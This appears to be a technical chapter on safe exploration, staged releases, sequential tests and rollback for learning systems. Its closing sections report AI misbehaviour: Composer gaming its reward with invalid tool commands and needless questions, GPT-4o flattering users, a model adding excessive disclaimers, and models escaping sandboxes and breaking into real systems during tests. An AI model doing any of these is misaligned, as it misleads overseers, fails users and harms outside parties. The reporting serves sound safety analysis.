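Mapping the entire safe region can waste trials. If the engine needs only 8 bar, which setting 4 provides, there is no reason to test setting 6 to find out whether 7 is safe.

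Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), avoid this waste with an algorithm called GoOSE. It works as an addition to an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety:

1. The ordinary algorithm suggests an action from the *optimistic set*, which contains everything that might still turn out to be safe.
2. If the action is in the certified set, the system takes it.
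3. Otherwise, GoOSE looks for uncertified actions that could lead to the suggested one, such as those on the cheapest path to it. It measures a certified action that could help certify them.
4. It repeats step 3 until it either certifies the suggestion or shows that it can't do so at the required accuracy. In the second case, it removes the suggestion and returns to step 1.

GoOSE also certifies more states from the same measurements. At each update, SafeMDP adds only states one step from the current safe set, while GoOSE repeats the certification until the set stops growing. In a chain of ten states where each lower bound is high enough to certify the next state, SafeMDP needs nine updates and GoOSE needs one. If the operator updates the safe set only between deployments, GoOSE could reduce nine deployments to one.

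The team compared the methods on finding a safe path to a goal. In 800 artificial grid worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many safety measurements as GoOSE to find its first path. In 64 problems on maps of Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP, and the cost of the rover's route during exploration was 13% of SafeMDP's. Another method, SEO, needed 38% as many measurements as SafeMDP and had less than 1% of its exploration cost, but SEO took about five times as much computing time per step and couldn't guarantee finding a path.

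How many measurements GoOSE saves depends on the goal and on how well it chooses what to measure. Its worst-case theoretical limit on measurements is the same as for exploring the whole safe region. These experiments also used narrower bounds than the proof requires.

### Learning how a system behaves while limiting its cost

SafeMDP assumes that the operator knows where actions lead, which rules out many real machines. In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), the system instead learns its own dynamics. The safe set contains whole policies. The task is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which here means that a policy's expected total safety cost over a run may not exceed a limit d.

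1. Start with at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics, and keep every version of it that is plausible given the data.
3. Calculate each candidate policy's expected cost under the worst plausible version. Rule out the policy if this exceeds d.
4. From the remaining policies, deploy the one whose run would pass through the states where the model is most uncertain.
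5. Return to step 2. After a set number of runs, switch to choosing the policy with the highest reward, under the same cost limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe deploys has an expected cost within the limit d. This is again a limit on an average, so if each collision costs 1 and d is 25, a policy may average 25 collisions per run. Setting d to zero would forbid all collisions, because costs can't be negative. But the theory assumes normally distributed disturbances, which can be of any size. If a large enough disturbance could cause a collision, no policy has an expected cost of zero, and ActSafe has no safe policy to start from.

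The theory also requires many runs. The number required grows with at least the sixth power of a run's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian-process models on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart. The pendulum had a speed limit, and the cart had to stay near the centre. ActSafe explored for ten runs in each task and incurred no safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty when checking safety incurred costs, as did an exploration method with no safety limit. ActSafe's final policies earned somewhat less reward. The software replaced the exact safe set with a large penalty for breaking the limit and a sample of possible outcomes, so the proof doesn't guarantee the zero cost seen in these experiments.

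The team then used neural networks to control simulated robots from camera images. For the first 200,000 of five million training steps, the system collected data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a network with random initial settings can't predict what is safe. After that, the score for unsafe behaviour was limited to 25 per 1,000-step run. ActSafe kept this score much lower than the other methods did, though LAMBDA earned slightly more reward. In three harder versions of the tasks, where rewards were rare, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

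A safety limit can reduce the data a system needs. In a harder version of the cart task, ActSafe learned to swing up the pole after a million exploration steps. The method with no safety limit still failed at a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to ActSafe's smaller search area, which happened to contain the useful states.

### A fixed policy that moves along the edge

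ActSafe changes its policy after each run, and SafeOpt may change its choice after each trial. If every change needs approval, the operator may prefer to keep one policy for the whole deployment and have it collect data near the edge of the known region. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trains such a policy in a simulator.

Their method gives each state s an uncertainty score U(s), which is higher where the simulator is less reliable. The operator chooses a middle level, U_mid, where new data would be useful but the system can still recover. In two dimensions, the states at this level form a curve around each uncertain area, like a contour line around a hill.

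The obvious approach is to reward the system for being on the curve:

reward = exp( −κ × [U(s)/U_mid − 1]² )

where κ controls how quickly the reward falls on either side. The reward is 1 anywhere on the curve. A system that reaches the curve and stands still for 50 steps earns 50, and so does one that travels around it perfectly. The moving system risks drifting off the curve and losing reward, so training favours standing still. The 50 records then all describe nearly the same state.

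A reward for moving towards the curve doesn't solve this, because travel along the curve leaves U unchanged and earns nothing. Roknilamouki's team therefore adds a reward for movement along it:

reward = α(s) × ⟨∇U(s), step⟩ + β(s) × ⟨W∇U(s), step⟩

The gradient ∇U(s) points in the direction uncertainty rises fastest. The angle brackets give how far a step goes in a given direction, multiplied by the size of the gradient. The weight α(s) is positive below U_mid and negative above it, so the first term draws the system towards the curve from either side. In two dimensions, the matrix W turns the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards moving around the curve in one direction. Its weight β(s), which is unrelated to SafeOpt's β, is 1 on the curve and shrinks away from it.

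If the gradient on the curve has size 2, a step of 0.1 in the rewarded direction gives a reward of 0.2. The same step in the opposite direction gives -0.2, and standing still gives 0. The task's own reward is added to this, so the policy is also rewarded for finishing the task.

In a test of the method, a point moved around a square and had 60 steps to reach a goal. With the reward for the level alone, the point stayed in a small part of the curve and jittered at random. With the new reward, it circled the uncertain area and then went to the goal. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the share of time near the curve rose from about 10% to over 75%, unsafe moves fell to zero by the end of training, and the point reached the goal nearly every time.

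The experiments give evidence about the shape of the reward but not about safety on a real machine. The researchers supplied U as a formula, whereas a real system would have to estimate it, and the theory holds only if the estimate never understates the simulator's error. Roknilamouki and colleagues say that standard uncertainty measures don't guarantee this without further calibration. In more than two dimensions, there are many ways to rotate the gradient, and a fixed W may send the system round a single loop and leave most of the boundary unexplored. The experiments also don't test whether the new data improve the next policy.

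The reward doesn't enforce a hard limit either. The team's analysis shows the first term cancels out over time, apart from a small error. A system that enters the uncertain area loses reward on the way in and gets it back on the way out, so it loses little more than the time it could have spent circling. A large enough task reward inside the area could make the visit worthwhile. If a single visit could cause permanent damage, the operator needs a separate mechanism to block the visit.

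### Learning about dangerous actions outside normal service

A learning system can fail repeatedly in a simulator without doing real harm. A driving system, for example, can crash thousands of times and learn which situations lead to a crash. But a system can learn only about the kinds of failure that the simulator can represent. If a pump simulator leaves out air bubbles in the pipe, a system trained in it won't learn about the pressure drop they cause.

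To test ActSafe's move from a simulator to a changed environment, As and colleagues trained a simulated robot for 300,000 steps, then altered its motor or the friction of the floor. A version that didn't allow for uncertainty and enforced the cost limit differently didn't always stay within that limit after the change. The full method did better on safety, but its caution sometimes reduced the reward. A simulator can therefore provide the starting policy, as long as the system still allows for the simulator's errors.

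A *backup controller* is a trusted rule that takes over when the system approaches a limit. A *safety filter* changes an unsafe action before the machine carries it out. An operator can add a filter to almost any learning method. But As and colleagues caution that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, since the learner may keep proposing actions that the filter replaces and never collect the data it needs.

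A backup has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the backup always brakes at that distance, the records will contain no evidence of whether the learned policy could have steered around an obstacle 30 metres away. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres, so a backup designed for dry roads would take over too late. The records should include both the proposed action and the one the machine carried out, because retraining may otherwise credit the learner's dangerous proposal with the backup's good result.

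Human takeover has the same gap and adds a delay. If the driver needs two seconds to react, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 40 metres before it starts to brake. The selective-labels problem also recurs, because a takeover shows that a person thought the situation was dangerous but not what would have happened without it.

Operators can also try dangerous actions under supervision, where a failure does less damage. They can run the pump on a test bench with no engine attached and let the pressure fall below 5 bar to see how quickly it drops. This gives direct evidence about unsafe pressures, but the pump may behave differently under the heat and vibration of a real engine. Many medical treatments have no equivalent of the test bench, and the remaining option is to move away from a known safe dose in small steps.

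### Does certification need data from the unsafe side?

A classifier usually learns a boundary from examples on both sides, so a system that has only ever been safe may be unable to learn where danger begins. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) uses a classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones and derives an upper limit on the probability of failure.

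A learner doesn't always need unsafe examples. In the pump example, SafeOpt certified setting 6 without any measurement of a pressure below 5 bar. It needed a reading that showed how far each tested setting was from the limit, and a bound on how fast that reading could change. If the only readings were "engine working" and "engine destroyed", no safe trial would show how close the limit was.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the bound itself. Suppose bubbles form in the pump between settings 6 and 7, and the pressure drops by 6 bar. Every measurement from settings 2 to 6 could still fit the assumed limit, L, of 2 bar per setting. After measuring at least 9.2 bar at setting 6, SafeOpt would certify setting 7 as safe. The true pressure there is at most 4.4 bar, so the first trial would destroy the engine. More measurements from the safe side wouldn't have revealed the drop, so L has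 to come from physics, a test bench or records of similar pumps that failed.

The experiments also relied on more than safe trials. For the Mars maps, Turchetta's team tuned GoOSE's model using 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations on each map, whether or not the rover could safely reach them. The researchers note that such measurements could come from satellite images. ActSafe's camera-based tasks began with 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. Both are legitimate ways to prepare a system, but because of them, the results don't show how well the methods would work with data from safe trials alone.

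An operator who doubts L can assume a larger value, but this makes the safe set smaller. If the pressure might change by 4 bar per setting, the pump's existing measurements no longer certify setting 2 or setting 6 as safe. Setting 6 could still be certified if further trials of setting 5 showed a pressure of at least 9 bar. No number of trials inside the safe set could certify setting 2, because that would require at least 9 bar at setting 3, which has at most 8.3.

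## Running, monitoring and stopping live deployments

A policy can pass every test on old records and still fail in use, because the users or the equipment may have changed since. Suppose the operator of the example service has retrained and wants to release a policy that divides requests evenly between answers A and B. A careful release would go as follows:

1. Write down which results will stop the deployment and who may stop it.
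2. Restore the old policy once as a drill, to confirm that it still works.
3. Assign a small share of users at random to the new policy. Keep the others on the old one as a *control group*.
4. For every decision, record the user's group, the state, the action, the probability of that action and the outcome.
5. Keep both policies fixed while the batch accumulates.
6. Raise the new policy's share in stages if the results are acceptable. If they meet a stopping rule, restore the old policy.
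7. Retrain after the batch is complete.

If the operator changes the new policy partway through, even to fix a small fault, the changed version should go back to the first stage, because the earlier results came from a different policy.

### Comparing two policies under the same conditions

Without a control group, the operator would have to compare the new policy with the old one's past results. Suppose requests become harder just as the new policy starts, so that the old policy's success rate would drop from 60% to 55%. A new policy that succeeds 57% of the time would look three points worse than the old one, although it is two points better on the same requests.

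A staged release can mislead the operator even with a control group. In this example, the new policy gets 10% of requests in the first week and 50% in the second, when requests are harder:

| Week | New policy | Old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) |
| 2 | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) |
| Both | 3,100 of 6,000 (51.7%) | 7,900 of 14,000 (56.4%) |

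The policies do equally well each week, but the new one looks almost five points worse overall because most of its requests came in the harder week. The operator should compare the policies within each stage before combining the results.

The stages also change the action probabilities. The old policy gives B to 2% of requests and the new one gives it to 50%, so B's overall probability is 6.8% in the first week and 26% in the second. B succeeds on half its requests in the second week, but an operator who reweighted that week's records using the old 2% instead of 26% would estimate its success rate at 650%. That error is obvious, but a smaller one in the recorded probabilities could go unnoticed.

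### Raising exposure in stages

An early stage limits how many people a bad policy can affect, but it can detect only common faults. The table assumes 10,000 requests per stage.

| Share on new policy | Uses | Harm rate that a harmless stage rules out | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | above 3% | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | above 0.3% | 37% |
| 50% | 5,000 | above 0.06% | 0.7% |

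A harm that affects one user in 1,000 would therefore probably appear only after the policy had reached a large share of users. Each stage also has to last long enough for results to arrive. If users take a week to complain, a two-day stage provides little information about complaints.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

An operator will want to check the results often, but an ordinary statistical test is valid for only one look. Suppose both groups receive the same policy, and the operator compares them ten times at equal intervals, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. It rises to about 37% with 100 looks and approaches 100% if the looks continue forever.

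One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and require a larger difference at each. For ten looks, raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.56 standard errors brings the total chance of a false alarm back to 5%. If each group has 1,000 requests at the first look and both succeed about 60% of the time, the difference must reach 5.6 percentage points instead of 4.3. At the last look, with 10,000 requests in each group, the difference must reach 1.8 points instead of 1.4.

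A *sequential test* can also allow a look after every request. To check whether the new policy falls below the 57% floor, the operator keeps a running score that starts at 1:

- After a success, multiply the score by 0.50/0.57, or about 0.88.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.50/0.43, or about 1.16.
- Stop the deployment if the score reaches 20.

If the true success rate is exactly 57%, the average multiplier is 0.57 × 0.50/0.57 + 0.43 × 0.50/0.43 = 1, so the expected score stays constant. A score of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the operator checks and however long the deployment lasts. This is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

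The 0.50 in the multipliers tunes the test to detect a success rate near 50%. Replacing it with 0.55 for successes and 0.45 for failures makes the test more sensitive to small shortfalls but slower to detect large ones. The table gives the approximate number of uses before the test stops a bad policy.

| True success rate | Tuned to 50% | Tuned to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 230 |
| 50% | 300 | 610 |
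| 55% | may never stop | 3,700 |

The operator can also choose a different error rate for each decision. Stopping a good policy by mistake only causes a delay, so the operator might accept a 20% chance of it. This lowers the stopping score from 20 to 5 and cuts the wait almost in half. Wrongly extending a bad policy to everyone does more damage, so it needs a stricter test. If a single injury would be unacceptable, the rule should be to stop at the first one.

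### Restoring the old policy

Detecting a fault quickly does little good if restoring the old policy is slow. Suppose the service handles 10,000 requests a day and the new policy succeeds only 40% of the time. If everyone receives it, the first test needs about 80 requests, or 12 minutes, during which the service loses 16 successes compared with the old policy. If restoring the old policy then takes 24 hours, the service loses another 2,000.

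With only 5% of users on the new policy, the test takes about four hours, but the system loses only 100 successes during the 24-hour delay. If all users were on the new policy, restoring the old one within an hour would limit the loss to about 83. The operator can therefore limit the damage by starting with few users or by restoring the old policy quickly, and should time the restoration in the drill.

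The old policy may also perform worse than before, because users who received bad answers may have left and the software around the policy may have changed. The operator should mark the records from the failed deployment so that the next retraining doesn't treat a technical fault as a bad action.

### Exploration on a video platform

On a recommendation service, exploration has immediate downsides, but its benefits may take months to appear. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these benefits on a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, don't name the platform.

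In the first experiment, the treatment group's system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, while the control group's system filled every slot in the usual way. The team divided the videos as well as the users, and each group saw only its own videos, so that a video that became popular through exploration in one group would not also reach the other. It gave each group the same share of videos as of users, such as 5% of each, because 5% of users could barely change the platform's data on its whole catalogue.

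A video left the exploration slots after it received a set number of positive responses, and the team counted only the positive responses it received after leaving. This kept the extra exposure from inflating the result. The table shows how many more videos passed each threshold in the treatment group.

| Positive responses after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
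| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The second experiment tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of successful videos. For four weeks, the system hid a random share of videos from one group, with 5% of traffic in each group. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. ("Satisfied" here is a prediction of how users would answer a survey.)

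Exploration increases the number of successful videos, and removing videos reduces satisfaction. The argument that exploration improves long-term satisfaction combines these two results, but neither experiment measured every step from exploration to long-term satisfaction. Adding videos may raise satisfaction less than removing them lowers it, and Su, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows.

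A third experiment ran for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each group. The treatment system replaced each video's predicted score with a random draw around it, using a spread given by

spread² = σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here φ is a list of the user's and video's features, Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over past records plus a small constant on the diagonal, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. The spread is larger when the records contain few similar cases, so an unfamiliar video sometimes gets a high enough score to appear. To save computation, the system recalculated Σ⁻¹ only once per training run and kept it fixed while serving users.

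Positive responses to recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of topics that users responded to rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users was also higher than in the control group. Both groups chose from the same videos this time, so some of the benefit may have reached the control group.

*PIE* (2023) used four groups on another recommender to separate the effect of showing exploratory content from the effect of learning from it. Showing the content without using the resulting data raised "strong creator connections", the study's measure of ties between users and creators, by 0.55%. Using the data without showing exploratory content had no clear effect. Doing both raised the measure by 3.50%, which suggests the data were useful mainly to a system that kept exploring.

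### Coding assistants that learn from users

The programming tool Cursor retrains and releases its Tab model several times a day. The model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting data from it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor has to release each update before it can compute the next one.

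A simplified version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. When it shows nothing, it gets no data on whether the user would have accepted, which is another case of selective labels.

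The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions with a 30% acceptance rate, users would accept 300 and reject 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions with a 38.4% acceptance rate, so users would accept about 303 and reject about 487. Most of the improvement would then come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects user responses to the current version, adjusts the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases the new version if it passes. In an A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up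 messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%.

Cursor measured its own products in both cases, and the Composer post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The short cycle also requires very reliable checks. A release every five hours would mean 144 releases in 30 days. If every new version were harmful and each had a 1% chance of wrongly passing the tests, the chance that at least one passed would be about 76%.

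### Robots retrained on their own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used larger batches and more human supervision. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model that controls two robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Their training method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. Start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then train it on demonstrations of the chosen task.
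2. Let the robot attempt the task, and label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, a human operator takes control to correct a mistake.
3. Using all the records so far, train a second network to predict how long success will take, with a large penalty for failure.
4. Mark an action as good if it led to enough improvement over that network's prediction. Mark every human correction as good.
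5. Train the policy on both good and bad actions, with the mark as an extra input. Set the mark to "good" when the robot next acts, and return to step 2.

RECAP keeps the failed attempts, which Dong's team also found useful in its smaller robot experiment. Each round restarts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected so far, because this helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

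The team tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. For espresso and varied laundry, successful completions per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by at least half. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. One round of data collection was often enough for a large improvement.

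The company that built the system reported these results, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. Marking every correction as good also assumes that the human is always right. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts vary in quality, so they use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and help with exploration. They use the robot's own attempts to improve details such as speed.

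### How a rising reward can hide a worse service

A system's average reward can rise because dissatisfied users leave. For example, the policy that cut new users' success rate to 30% averaged 57% across all users. If all 1,000 new users give up, the average rises to 60%, the rate among the 9,000 experienced users who remain. The operator can detect this by dividing successes by the number of users originally assigned to the policy, including those who left, which shows a fall from 57% to 54%.

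Users who stay may change too. A recommender learns from responses to what it has already shown, so people may see an ever narrower selection while the system becomes more confident in it. In the Google experiment, exploration also changed the behaviour of video creators, and those in the treatment group later produced more successful videos. A short test would have missed part of that effect. Keeping a small control group on the old policy for months makes such changes easier to measure, although its members miss any improvements during that time.

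The reward may also measure the wrong thing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for its Copilot assistant's suggestions. The company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much accepted text users kept.

One way Cursor's model Composer learned to avoid a bad reward was to send invalid commands to its tools when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor originally discarded training examples containing these commands, so Composer received no penalty for them. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. Attempting it earns −0.6 on average, while sending an invalid command earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

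Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward. The operator can catch problems like this by monitoring quantities outside the reward, such as how often the system attempts the task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulator, because users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less convincing when users enjoy a response that later harms them.

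An update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, failed in this second way in April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of each change.

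The updated model did well on OpenAI's usual offline tests, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to release the update based on the user data. A stricter statistical test of the same ratings would only have made the company more confident that users liked the update.

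The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay affected many conversations.

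OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and specific tests for flattery.

Reward errors can affect behaviour outside the task that produced them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026. The model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" that the task never mentioned and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared.

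In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairs. To study the effect of such faults, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training and several public models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of its real incidents.

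### What the 2026 training pauses cost

Those incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers then stopped some of their training and testing. OpenAI describes its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) and The Tribune (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) report that OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

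| Company | What it paused | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Testers follow new rules on isolation, scope and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks for most; some still paused on 31 August | Real-time detection of escape attempts; manual review for some environments |
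| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attack tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

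Neither company's account gives the total cost. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that the new monitoring, which continued after training resumed, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. At that rate, a budget that once paid for 120 practice runs would now pay for about 100, if the monitored computation were the only expense.

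Both companies reduced the delay by restarting some work before the rest. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time and moved safety work to the new environments first, while Anthropic resumed most training and left some high-risk environments closed. These pauses affected research systems, so they are only indirect evidence about a service that learns from customers. The operator of such a service can usually keep the old policy running while data collection stops, so the main drawback of a pause is that later improvements are delayed.
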